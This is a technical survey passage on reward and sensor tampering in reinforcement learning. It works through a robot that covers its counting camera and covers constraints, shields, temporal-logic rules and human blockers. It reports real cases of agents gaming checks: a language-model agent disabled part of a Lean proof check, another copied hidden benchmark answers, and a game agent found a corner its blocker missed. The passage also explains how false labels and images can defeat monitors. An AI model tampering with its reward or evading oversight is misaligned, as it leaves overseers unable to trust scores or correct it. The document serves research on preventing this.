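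None of the tasks described for Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium or CRAX lets the agent alter its reward or cost signal, so the secure feedback assumption holds by construction. The closest thing to tampering in a constrained benchmark is in *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), where the simulator can distort the robot's measurements of its own state. But the experimenter chooses these distortions, and the robot can't introduce them to raise its reward. The tomato world allows tampering, but it has no cost that marks the bucket as forbidden. REALab also lets agents alter their feedback, but it isn't a benchmark for constrained learning.

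If someone added the sorting robot to Safety Gym in the usual way, the simulator would record a safety violation each time the robot crossed the wet floor and would count the sorted parcels directly. Covering the camera would not increase the count, so a robot could get a perfect score without ever having an incentive to cover it. A robot trained with the same algorithm might still cover the camera in a real warehouse, where the count depends on the camera's image.

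## Why does a tampering action usually count as safe?

In every method described so far, an action counts as safe if it respects the costs or rules that the designers wrote down. A cost function normally assigns 0 to actions that nobody thought about. OpenAI's introduction to its *Safety Gym* benchmark compares the Lagrange multiplier to a fine for car collisions. Raising that fine doesn't penalise tampering if the cost function assigns tampering a cost of 0.

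Designers can forget ordinary harms too, such as knocking over a vase. But an agent usually gains nothing by breaking a vase, whereas tampering can raise the observed reward, and training then reinforces it.

### The sorting robot with the camera in reach

In this example, the sorting robot can reach its camera again, and the limit on expected cost per shift is still $d = 5$. The table gives the policy with the highest observed reward in each case.

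| Case | Best policy over 20 steps | Observed reward | True reward | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera out of reach | 5 crossings, 15 long routes | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Covering has no label | 20 coverings | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Covering costs 1, one shared limit of 5 | 5 coverings, 15 long routes | 65 | 15 | 5 |
| Covering has its own limit of 0 | 5 crossings, 15 long routes | 25 | 25 | 5 for the floor, 0 for covering |
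| The same, but covering blanks the cost sensor | 20 coverings | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Without a label, covering earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 0, so the robot does it on every step. The recorded cost stays 5 below the limit and the Lagrange multiplier stays at 0, so the robot behaves exactly as it would with no constraint. If the algorithm had a proof of zero violations, that guarantee would still hold, even though the robot sorted no parcels. Assuming high costs for unfamiliar actions would only delay this outcome, because every trial of covering returns a cost of 0.

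Suppose the designers notice the problem and give covering a cost of 1, which counts towards the same limit. Compared with the long route, a crossing adds 1 observed parcel per unit of cost and a covering adds 9. The robot therefore uses its whole limit on covering and scores $5 \times 10 + 15 \times 1 = 65$. The multiplier settles at $\lambda = 9$, where covering is worth $10 - 9 = 1$, the same as the long route, and a crossing is worth $2 - 9 = -7$. For any limit $d$ up to 20, the observed reward is $20 + 9d$ and the true reward is $20 - d$, so raising the limit by 1 reduces the number of parcels actually delivered by 1.

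They could also give covering a higher cost, $w$. Covering then yields $9/w$ observed parcels per unit of cost, and the robot prefers crossing once $w$ exceeds 9. But to choose $w$, they have to know how much the robot can gain by tampering. If the program misread a dark image as 100 parcels, $w$ would have to exceed 99.

Setting a separate limit of zero on covering the camera makes this calculation unnecessary. The number of coverings can't be negative, so an average of zero means the robot never covers the camera, whatever it would gain. The parcel count then returns to 25, the number without tampering.

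This describes the policy that solves the problem, but an agent may still tamper while learning it. With the Lagrangian method and the step size of 0.03 used earlier, the penalty for covering the camera starts at 0 and rises by 0.6 a round while the robot covers it on every step. Covering looks better than crossing until the penalty passes 8, so the robot does nothing but cover the camera for the first 14 rounds.

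In the last case, the designers also use the counting camera to detect violations. When the robot covers the lens, the system records neither a crossing nor a covering. Both limits appear to hold, and the robot again gets an observed reward of 200 and a true reward of 0.

### Three conditions for excluding an act

A constraint can be relied on to exclude a tampering action, however much the action pays, only if

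- the designers have labelled the action,
- the limit on that label is zero,
- the agent can't corrupt the label.

The training algorithm must also satisfy the constraint in practice. Weaker arrangements can sometimes prevent tampering. If the only way to the camera led across the wet floor, a limit of zero crossings would protect the camera by accident. A limit of five would not, because the robot could cross once and then tamper with the lens for the rest of the shift.

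A large enough penalty for tampering can also work. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, 20 agents trained with each of four penalties per use of the tamper action. One agent learned the door task with no penalty, three with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with penalties of 0.1 and 1. At 0.1, seven agents still tampered at least once per episode. In an exact calculation on a smaller grid, the best policy stopped tampering at a penalty of about 0.011, so 0.01 was slightly too low. The best policy in that environment solves the task even without a penalty, so the penalty mainly helped the agents learn, but for the sorting robot it has to change which policy is best.

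Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested labels on an agent that hides dirt. A cleaning robot can carry four pieces of dirt to a bin or put a rug over them, and a cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. An agent trained on the sensor's score used the rug twice and delivered nothing. Osei then added a cost of 1 for covering dirt and for still holding a piece when the episode ended. An agent trained with this cost reached the same sensor score of 23, never used the rug and delivered two pieces.

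In this small world, the cost measures the sensor's error exactly. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has either reached the bin or incurred a cost, so over an episode

$$\text{gain in sensor score} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}.$$

If a hard cap keeps the cost at or below $K$, the number of deliveries is at least the gain minus $K$, so the sensor is fully reliable only when $K = 0$. Similarly, the sorting robot's observed reward equals its true reward plus 10 for each covering.

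Osei's experiment tested a fixed penalty, not the hard cap. It also didn't isolate the penalty's effect, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the demonstrations and the true reward fell back towards the first agent's. Osei describes the final policy as free of both exploits, but it recorded a cost of 1 without using the rug, which means it finished the episode holding a piece of dirt.

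The costs also targeted exploits that the first agent had already found. Similarly, *IR³* (2026), a method for language models, can suppress reward hacking with a hard constraint only after separating the estimated reward into a "hacking" part and a "clean" part.

### Two worlds that look the same

An agent can't work out from rewards alone that a dark image doesn't mean ten parcels, unless someone restricts the forms that corruption can take. Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017.

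Their theorem concerns regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for the world it is in. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a set of possible worlds, and let $\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t)$ be the largest regret of policy $\pi$ in any of them after $t$ steps from state $s_0$. Rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. If $\mathcal{M}$ includes every true reward function and every corruption function, then for every $\pi$, $s_0$ and $t$,

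$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\check\pi}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, s_0, t).$$

No agent's worst case is therefore less than half as bad as that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. If the true reward in state $s$ is $\dot R(s)$, it is $1 - \dot R(s)$ in the mirror, and the mirror's corruption function reverses the change before the agent sees anything. Here are the sorting robot's rewards divided by ten, ignoring the cost of crossings:

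| Action | Observed in both worlds | True in the warehouse | True in the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wet floor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true total rewards in the two worlds over 20 steps always add up to 20. The best possible total is 4 in the warehouse and 20 in the mirror. Covering throughout has a regret of 4 in the warehouse and 0 in the mirror, crossing throughout has a regret of 0 in the warehouse and 4 in the mirror, and always taking the long route has a regret of 2 in each. Because the best totals add up to 24, the two regrets add up to 4 for any policy, so at least one of them is 2 or more. The general proof applies this argument to the world with the widest gap between its best and worst policies.

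The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't imply that any particular agent will tamper. The mirror world is absurd to the designers because they know what a warehouse is for, but the robot can't learn that from the rewards.

### Assumptions that escape the theorem

Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by ruling out some of these worlds. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt, and that the designers may have secured some known states, such as those in which the agent is back in the lab. Under these assumptions alone, an ordinary agent's average regret per step can be as high as $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of unsecured states, even if the agent can reach and stay in any state and most states are rewarding. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward can do equally badly, because it settles on a preferred state and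 can't tell whether that state is corrupt.

**Quantilisation** avoids having a single favourite. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. Suppose high rewards are common enough that at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the states qualify. If $\lvert S\rvert$ is the number of states, the expected true reward per step is at least

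$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)\lvert S\rvert}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/\lvert S\rvert}$, which limits the average regret per step to $1 - \big(1 - \sqrt{q/\lvert S\rvert}\big)^2$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, that limit is about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tried this in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. When four other tiles correctly showed a reward of 0.9, the standard algorithm Q-learning averaged a true reward of 0.009, and a quantilising agent with $\delta = 0.8$ averaged 0.765. With only one such tile, the quantilising agent averaged 0.049. The method needs many legitimate options that look nearly as good as tampering. The sorting robot has none, so any threshold above 2 parcels leaves covering as its only choice.

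Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume instead that true rewards change gradually between states and corrupt rewards stand out. The designers supply a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states may differ by no more than that distance. They also assume that corrupt states break this rule more severely than uncorrupted ones. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule, then removes them, worst first, until the next state no longer conflicts with those that remain.

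In a five-by-five grid where corrupt corners showed a reward of 11 instead of 6, an ordinary agent collected an observed reward of 73 but a true reward of 48. An agent with the detector reached 64 on both, matching an agent trained on the true reward, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes. The agent with the detector also succeeded in a second grid where the best route had to pass through corrupt cells.

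Covering the camera is spiky in this sense because the program reads the dark image as 10 parcels, while no honest step exceeds 2. If the program read a dark image as 2 parcels, the spike would disappear. But covering would then earn as much as a crossing, at no cost, and the best policies would cover the camera on at least 15 of the 20 steps.

Other work, such as *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022), lets corruption vary from round to round and requires only a bound on the total. This suits occasional interference, but a robot that covers its camera all day adds 200 false parcels per shift, so the total eventually exceeds any fixed bound.

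Designers can also supply experience that they know is free of tampering. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses such experience to train an initial estimate of how good a policy is. When a later reward is far from what the agent predicted, the algorithm compares the policy it would learn with the new experience to the one it would learn without it. It discards the experience if the current estimate scores the first policy lower.

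This method performed about as well as training on the true reward in four gridworlds, including tomato watering, and three simulated robot tasks. But for the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected the initial experience in copies of the environment without the means of tampering, so they had to know what to remove. In tomato watering, they also scored policies with a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort. Their guarantee is that if the estimated return is always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the forecast policy's true return by at most $2\epsilon$.

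Designers could also avoid this problem by building the reward channel so that the agent can learn a state's reward while it is in a different state.

### What follows for costs

Everitt and colleagues state their theorem for rewards, but the same proof seems to extend to costs. Suppose that recorded costs can differ from true costs in any way. Then for each world in which every step costs 0 or 1, there is another with identical records in which the true costs of 0 and 1 are swapped. Over a 20-step shift, any policy's expected true costs in the two worlds add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. No policy can therefore meet a limit of 5 in both worlds, and a record showing no costs is not evidence that the agent behaved safely.

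Research on constrained MDPs does consider corrupted costs, but usually not the kind that tampering produces. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) lets costs change arbitrarily between episodes. It measures corruption by adding up their distances from a fixed "uncorrupted" cost function, chosen to make this sum as small as possible. If a covered sensor reads 0 in every episode, the measured corruption is zero because the false reading never changes.

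Labels such as "camera covered" can also be corrupted if the agent's information about its state can be. In their 2017 model, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, and they leave open what happens when that information can be corrupted too.

### Do constraints only move the problem?

One objection is that designers can get cost functions wrong too. Ray and colleagues answer that a rule against striking people should carry over between tasks. They divide the specification into "do"s and "don't"s. A learner that uses this division has fewer possibilities to search and should need less data. The "do"s may transfer badly, since a reward for assembling widgets may reveal little about how to assemble doodads. Ray and colleagues conjecture that the "don't"s are easier to learn and transfer better.

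The rule against hitting people transfers from one factory to another because hitting someone is much the same in all of them. But whether an act is tampering depends on how the designers produce the reward. If a scale under the conveyor belt, rather than the camera, counted the parcels, covering the camera would be harmless and leaning on the scale would be tampering.

A tampering action may also look ordinary. Everitt and colleagues (2021) point out that holding a picture in front of a camera doesn't change how the camera works, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The picture breaks the link between the image and the facts that matter for the task, so nobody can tell whether the act is tampering without knowing which facts those are. In another of their examples, a robot starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks over diamonds, and a user corrects it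 when the robot passes by. Taking a path around the user counts as tampering because the designers were relying on the correction, even though walking around a person is usually polite.

A rule against tampering therefore may not carry over to a new task, which is the same weakness that Ray and colleagues see in reward functions. Their reply still works where the reward channel stays the same. If a company installs the same camera and counting program in a hundred warehouses, a label that marks covering the lens as unsafe should carry over from sorting parcels to stacking them. When the channel changes, only the wording of an instruction such as "do not interfere with your reward" carries over. Someone has to work out again which objects, programs and people it refers to, and people who teach the rule by example need new examples for each channel, including tricks that no agent has tried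 yet.

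## Can a temporal-logic rule say that the reward channel is intact?

A shield needs a rule about facts that are true or false at each step, so it can't enforce an instruction as vague as "do not interfere with your reward". The table lists four rules that the designers of the sorting robot might try.

| Rule | Safety property? | What a shield would need | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lens is never covered | Yes | A reliable label for "covered" | Every other way of changing the count |
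| Observed reward always equals true reward | Yes | The true reward at every step | A channel that the robot controls but has not yet misused |
| The robot affects the reward only through the parcels it sorts | No, it compares runs | A model of the whole reward channel | A channel that is wrong in the same way in every run |
| The robot never touches the camera | Yes | The position of the arm | Interference without contact |

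Most of the theory behind these verdicts comes from computer security, and applying it to the robot's reward is an extrapolation.

### The lens and the number

The lens rule, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{covered}$, has the same form as "the tank never overflows", and a shield can enforce it in the same way. But it is hard to define what counts as covering. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes this problem for a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the rule works only if its definition of sending includes them all. Likewise, the definition of "covered" must include cases where the robot blocks the view with a tall parcel or switches off the lights.

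The rule must also concern something the robot can prevent. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by stopping a program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If dust or a worker's coat could cover the lens at any moment, the robot could not win the safety game, so no shield for the lens rule would exist.

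The second rule in the table, $\mathbf{G}(\text{observed reward} = \text{true reward})$, expresses what the designers want much more directly. It is a safety property because a single step where the two rewards differ violates it permanently. But the shield needs the true reward at every step to check the rule, and designers who had the true reward could train the robot on it and ignore the camera.

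The rule might instead compare the camera's count with that of a scale under the conveyor belt. This works until the robot finds a way to fool both. Counting errors will also sometimes make the two counts differ when nobody has tampered. If the rule tolerates a difference of one parcel per step, a robot that can add one false parcel at a time gains 20 per shift without breaking it. The comparison also comes too late for a shield, which has to block an action before the counts differ. The shield's model must therefore predict which actions will corrupt the count.

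### Influence through permitted routes

The rule about influence needs no list of forbidden acts. In computer security, one part of a system is *noninterfering* with another if nothing it does can change what the other part observes. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out a test for this:

1. Take any sequence of actions $\alpha$ and record what the protected part observes afterwards.
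2. Delete every action by a part that must not influence it. Call the result $\text{purge}(\alpha)$.
3. Run the shortened sequence from the same starting state. The system passes if, for every $\alpha$,

$$\text{output}(\alpha) = \text{output}(\text{purge}(\alpha)).$$

If the protected part is the program that computes the reward, this test deletes all of the robot's actions, including sorting. A system without tampering therefore fails the test, because sorting a parcel is supposed to raise the reward.

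Rushby discusses an encryption device with the same difficulty. Messages must get from its private side to the network, but only through the encryption unit, or through a bypass for the address headers. Such a policy is *intransitive* because the private side may influence the encryption unit, and the encryption unit may influence the network side, but the private side may not influence the network side directly. The test for intransitive policies deletes an action only if no chain of permitted intermediaries acts after it.

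For the robot, the intermediary could be the bin that sorted parcels drop into. Suppose the robot places a parcel, the parcel drops into the bin, and the robot then covers the lens. The test keeps the placing action, because a drop follows it, and deletes the covering action. The program counts ten parcels when the lens is covered and one when it isn't, so the test exposes the tampering even though nobody has defined "covered".

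The test can still miss tampering that takes effect through later parcels. Suppose the robot attaches a mirror that makes the program count every later parcel twice. The system passes the test whether or not another parcel drops. If one does, the test treats the mirror as permitted influence and keeps it. If none does, the mirror has no effect, so deleting it changes nothing.

A stricter rule catches the mirror: two runs with the same sorted parcels so far must have the same observed rewards so far. Linear temporal logic can't express this, because each formula refers to a single run. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, whose formulas can refer to several runs at once. Let $n_\pi$ be the number of parcels sorted at a step of run $\pi$, and $r_\pi$ the observed reward at that step. Let $p\,\mathbf{W}\,q$ mean that $p$ stays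 true until $q$ becomes true, or forever if $q$ never does. The rule is then

$$\forall \pi\,\forall \pi'.\;\; (r_\pi = r_{\pi'})\;\mathbf{W}\;(n_\pi \neq n_{\pi'}).$$

The original sorting robot satisfies this rule even while it tampers. Covering the camera is its only action that sorts no parcels, so sorting zero parcels always earns a reward of 10 and no two runs conflict. Runs would conflict only if the robot could also wait, which sorts no parcels and earns no reward.

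Even then, the rule doesn't identify which of the two runs involves tampering. A shield could remove the conflict by stopping the robot from covering the lens, but it could also do so by stopping the robot from waiting, which would leave it free to cover the lens. A reward that depends only on the parcels satisfies the rule even if it scores them incorrectly. Rushby acknowledges a similar limit for the encryption device, where specifying what the encryption unit and bypass must do is a separate problem.

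### Why watching one run is not enough

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a *hyperproperty* as a condition on a whole set of runs. An ordinary rule allows or forbids each run on its own, whereas under a hyperproperty a run may be acceptable only because of what happens in other runs. In their example, requiring the mean response time in each run to be under one second is an ordinary rule, but requiring the mean over all runs to be under one second is a hyperproperty, because fast runs can make up for slow ones. By the same reasoning, the expected-cost limit of a constrained MDP is a hyperproperty.

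In 2000, Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program and stops it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor works under three restrictions:

- It observes only the current run, so it must judge each run on its own.
- It can't rely on later steps to repair a violation, because the run might end first.
- If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that a monitor can enforce under these restrictions is a safety property. Noninterference isn't one, so no such monitor can enforce it exactly. For example, a run in which the robot does nothing useful and receives a reward of 10 doesn't show whether waiting would also have earned 10. According to Schneider, replacing the forbidden step instead of stopping the program makes no material difference.

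But a shield has more information than such a monitor because it contains a model of what else could happen. Schneider put mechanisms with information about alternative runs in a separate class and left open how much they could enforce.

### Running two copies of the model

Some two-run conditions become ordinary safety properties if one compares two copies of the system. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition *2-safety* if every violation shows up in at most two finite runs and nothing later can undo it. They proved that for any such condition $K$ on a system $S$, there is an ordinary safety property $K'$ for which

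$$S \text{ satisfies } K \iff S \times S \text{ satisfies } K'.$$

Each state of the doubled system $S \times S$ is a pair of states of $S$, one for each of two copies running side by side. For the robot, the forbidden event is that both copies have sorted the same parcels but received different rewards. This happens immediately if one copy covers the camera on the first step while the other waits.

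A search through the doubled system could therefore reveal tampering that nobody had thought of. It would find the trick with the tall parcel if the model included parcel heights and the camera's line of sight. However, this requires a complete model of the camera, the counting program and everything the robot can do to them. Doubling the system also squares the number of states. The safety game for the water tank has 602 states, and doubling a system of that size would produce 362,404.

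Randomness can also break the rule without any tampering. If the camera sometimes misreads a parcel, two runs with the same parcels can earn different rewards. Security researchers have weaker conditions for random systems, which require only that each observation be consistent with some other run of the system. Clarkson and Schneider show that these aren't safety conditions even on sets of runs, so doubling the system doesn't help.

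A shield removes runs by blocking actions, and removing runs can also break some of these weaker conditions. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but removing the runs that output a fixed 0 or 1 leaves a program that always reveals the secret.

The theorem helps designers check a system, but building a shield takes one more decision. Only one robot exists, so the second copy is hypothetical, and designers must declare it the reference and specify that its camera is intact. The shield can then block any action that might earn the robot a different reward than it would earn the reference copy. But this is again the rule that observed reward equals true reward, except that the model now supplies the true reward.

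### Stricter rules that a shield can enforce

Designers can avoid comparing runs by enforcing a stricter rule on each run. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow take this approach, enforcing a safety property that rules out the flow but may also forbid harmless behaviour. In the extreme case, the rule prevents tampering by forbidding every action, which would keep a robot from ever leaving its dock.

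The rule "the robot never touches the camera" is more practical, because a shield can compute contact from the arm's joint angles. But the rule also prevents the robot from cleaning the lens, so dust may eventually corrupt the count that the rule was meant to protect. It also doesn't rule out tampering, because the tall parcel blocks the view without any contact.

The designers could allow cleaning if the counting program stops awarding parcels until a person has checked the lens:

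$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{touched} \rightarrow (\neg\text{counting}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{checked})\big).$$

Replacing $\mathbf{W}$ with $\mathbf{U}$ would require the check to happen eventually, so the rule would no longer be a safety property. With $\mathbf{W}$, the robot receives no reward until somebody comes to do the check. The rule still depends on the robot being unable to restart the count or fake the check.

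### When the label comes from the camera

All these rules assume that the labels are true. Schneider likewise assumes that a security monitor's input matches what the program actually does, and that the program cannot alter the monitor. If the label "covered" comes from the camera image, the robot can violate the first assumption. The label might correctly become true when the image is dark, but it can stay false if the robot hides the real belt behind a picture of an empty one, as in the example from Everitt and colleagues.

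A false label doesn't always defeat a shield, because the shield checks an action's predicted result before allowing it. Suppose the designers write a model in which the action "cover" always leads to a covered lens. The shield blocks the action while the lens is still clear and the label is still correct, so it never depends on the label of a covered lens. But if the model comes from recorded data, and the records show "not covered" after each covering, the shield will allow covering. The label also matters if the lens becomes blocked in a way that the model doesn't predict.

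The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use probability ranges that can cover changes the agent causes, such as an action that might knock the camera out of place. But the labelling function is fixed, so the ranges do not account for the possibility that a displaced camera is labelled as intact.

A partially observable MDP is a better model of unreliable sensors, because the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields exist for such models too, but that they require known dynamics. In principle, a shield can track every state that fits its observations and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. If an action might have blocked the lens and the image looks normal afterwards, the shield would still treat the lens as possibly blocked. This helps only if the shield's model allows for a normal image when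 the lens is blocked.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, treat everything out of a robot's sight as unsafe. Their robot moves through an unknown area and detects obstacles only at close range. The designers compute one small shield for each possible obstacle in advance, which takes a few minutes. As the robot discovers obstacles, the system combines the relevant shields, which takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step. Until it finds a suitable new shield, the robot stays within the area that was observable under the old one. In the experiments the shields were always safe, and adapting them was up to five times faster than computing them from scratch.

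For the sorting robot, the same caution would mean treating a missing image as a covered lens. This would catch a robot that blocks the camera completely, but not one that supplies a convincing false image. Corsi and colleagues assume that the sensors can miss distant obstacles, but they don't assume that the robot can make a nearby obstacle look like open floor.

### When the model leaves out the tampering

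Even perfect labels don't help if the shield's abstraction omits the tampering. Suppose the designers assume that only the action "cover" can block the lens. The robot takes the long route with a tall parcel and puts it down in front of the camera. The shield allows this because its model contains no transition from putting down a parcel to a blocked lens.

If the label is reliable, it becomes true, which the model had ruled out. Once the model has failed in this way, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues stops restricting the agent and allows even "cover". If the label stays false, the shield still forbids "cover" as before, while the parcel blocks the view.

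If the designers instead assume that any action might block the lens, no action is certain to satisfy the rule, so the winning region is empty and they can't build a shield. They have to know roughly which actions threaten the channel, which is much of what they hoped to learn from the formal method.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, repair the model when reality contradicts it. They write the specification as assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the agent. In one example, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The designers assume that the two never occur together, and if they do, the shield's behaviour is undefined. The repair works as follows:

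1. A checker compares each step with the assumptions and pauses the agent if one fails.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
3. If no shield can meet the guarantees under the weaker assumptions, the program weakens the guarantees too.
4. The system computes a new shield and the agent continues.

In tests on the mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, agents with these shields earned close to the best possible reward and complied fully with the specification. For the sorting robot, repair would begin only after the first parcel had blocked the lens, and only if the label recorded the blockage. The third step is also risky for a rule that protects the reward channel, because the repair might relax the rule that the lens stays clear if the robot could not avoid blocking the view occasionally.

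### Rewards computed from a formula

Designers can also use temporal logic to compute the reward itself. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) turns a formula into a monitor that rewards the agent at every step according to how far it has satisfied the formula. Labels such as $p$ take values from 0 to 1 instead of true or false. To evaluate "eventually $p$", the monitor stores the highest value of $p$ so far, and for "always $p$", the lowest. In the experiments, agents with these monitors completed tasks at least as well as agents rewarded only according to whether the formula was true or false.

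If the agent breaks a safety formula, the monitor fixes the reward at zero or a negative number for the rest of the run. With a reliable label for "covered", this would remove the sorting robot's incentive to cover the camera. If the robot covered it on the first step, it would lose the reward for the whole shift, and even on the last step it would earn less by covering the camera than by sorting a parcel.

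The monitor computes the reward entirely from the labels, so the labelling function is part of the reward channel, and someone who can corrupt a label can corrupt the reward. The effect depends on the formula. For "eventually $p$", a single false reading of 1 keeps the stored value at its maximum. For "always $p$", a false high reading can't erase an earlier low one, so the agent would have to corrupt the label before the violation was recorded.

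### Integrity rules for AI benchmarks

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) presents formal rules for a real kind of reward channel, the software that tests and scores language-model agents. These agents edit files and run programs, and a scoring procedure then checks their work. The paper's formal model describes the events that can affect a score, from setting up the task to releasing the result. It is written in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next.

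The model has seven integrity conditions. Six concern the structure of the evaluation, for example that a failed check cannot count as a pass. A program called a model checker verified that the model satisfies these six. The seventh is that the submitted work does the task as intended, which the model records but does not enforce.

Before a run begins, BenchShield traces how the agent could influence the score. Much like the two-copy method, it uses a model of the possible routes, but it doesn't compare pairs of runs. During the run, trusted software outside the agent's workspace records the relevant events. The labels therefore don't depend on the agent's account, although the method still assumes that the host computer and its operating system are secure.

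Zheng and colleagues tested this on 456 agent runs that people had examined for reward hacking, drawn from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. BenchShield was 96% accurate at distinguishing runs in which the agent exploited a weakness from runs in which the weakness was merely available. A detector that read only the transcript was 36% accurate. This is good evidence for collecting labels outside the agent's reach.

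Two of the exploits succeeded even though the scoring program ran in isolation from the agent. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. The agent was allowed to submit source code, and it changed that code to switch off part of the check, then supplied an invalid proof. The scoring program rebuilt the project as instructed and awarded full marks.

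In the other, the agent had to work out which telecom records referred to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public repository, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests. A different run solved the task from the data provided and received the same reward. The submitted file contained no record of how the agent had produced it, so checking it against the right answers, even correctly, could not show whether the agent had inferred or copied them. To detect the copying, someone had to judge what the downloaded files were.

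## Can the missing constraints be learned or predicted?

Designers who can't list every way of tampering may still recognise it when they see it. A person could watch the agent and step in, or an algorithm could infer the forbidden actions from what careful people avoid. Other methods learn from warnings alone, or predict before training which loophole an agent will find. All of these methods need labels, which help against tampering only if whoever or whatever supplies them can recognise tampering and can't be corrupted by the agent.

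### A person who blocks the agent

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, placed a person between a learning agent and three Atari games.

1. The agent proposes an action, and the person sees it together with the state of the game.
2. If the person considers the action catastrophic, they send a safe one instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
3. The system stores each state and action with a label for whether the person blocked it.
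4. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate these decisions and takes over for the rest of training.

The overseer decides case by case what counts as "catastrophic", so nobody has to define it in advance. In Pong, the overseer stopped the paddle from going near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent could not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it was not supposed to lose a life on the first level.

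The agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing a catastrophe, while agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. Penalties alone did not prevent every catastrophe. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of attempting the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten, because it kept forgetting what it had learned about the penalty.

Road Runner is the closest of the three to tampering, because the agent could score more by breaking the rule. An agent that dies at the right moment replays part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker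 did not block it. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

In effect, the agent had searched at random for situations that the Blocker misjudged, and the game rewarded it for finding one. If a Blocker guarded a camera, an agent would search in the same way for tricks that the Blocker fails to recognise.

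The other difficulty is the labour. The time a person must spend watching is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this was $0.8 \times 166 \times 120$ seconds, or a little over four hours. If the agent had attempted the forbidden move only once in 100,000 frames, the same Blocker would have taken 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges that an agent may take 100 million frames to reach, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year. A robot that tried to tamper once in a million steps would need about three years of continuous supervision by the same formula.

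Later work reduced the number of catastrophes without eliminating them. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) combined a blocker with an agent that learns a model of its world. In the island world from the gridworld suite, this agent had 22 catastrophes, while a simpler agent with a blocker had 157. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) trained several blockers to estimate how uncertain their judgement is. Such an estimate might have flagged the unfamiliar corner in Road Runner.

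Whether an overseer would recognise tampering depends on what they can see and understand. Someone standing in the warehouse would stop the sorting robot from reaching for the lens, but someone watching only through the counting camera would miss whatever the robot did outside the picture. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. But a robot could rewrite its counting program through a series of commands, none of which looks alarming. And if the agent talks to its overseer, as an assistant does, it may influence the person as well as the Blocker.

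### What careful people avoid

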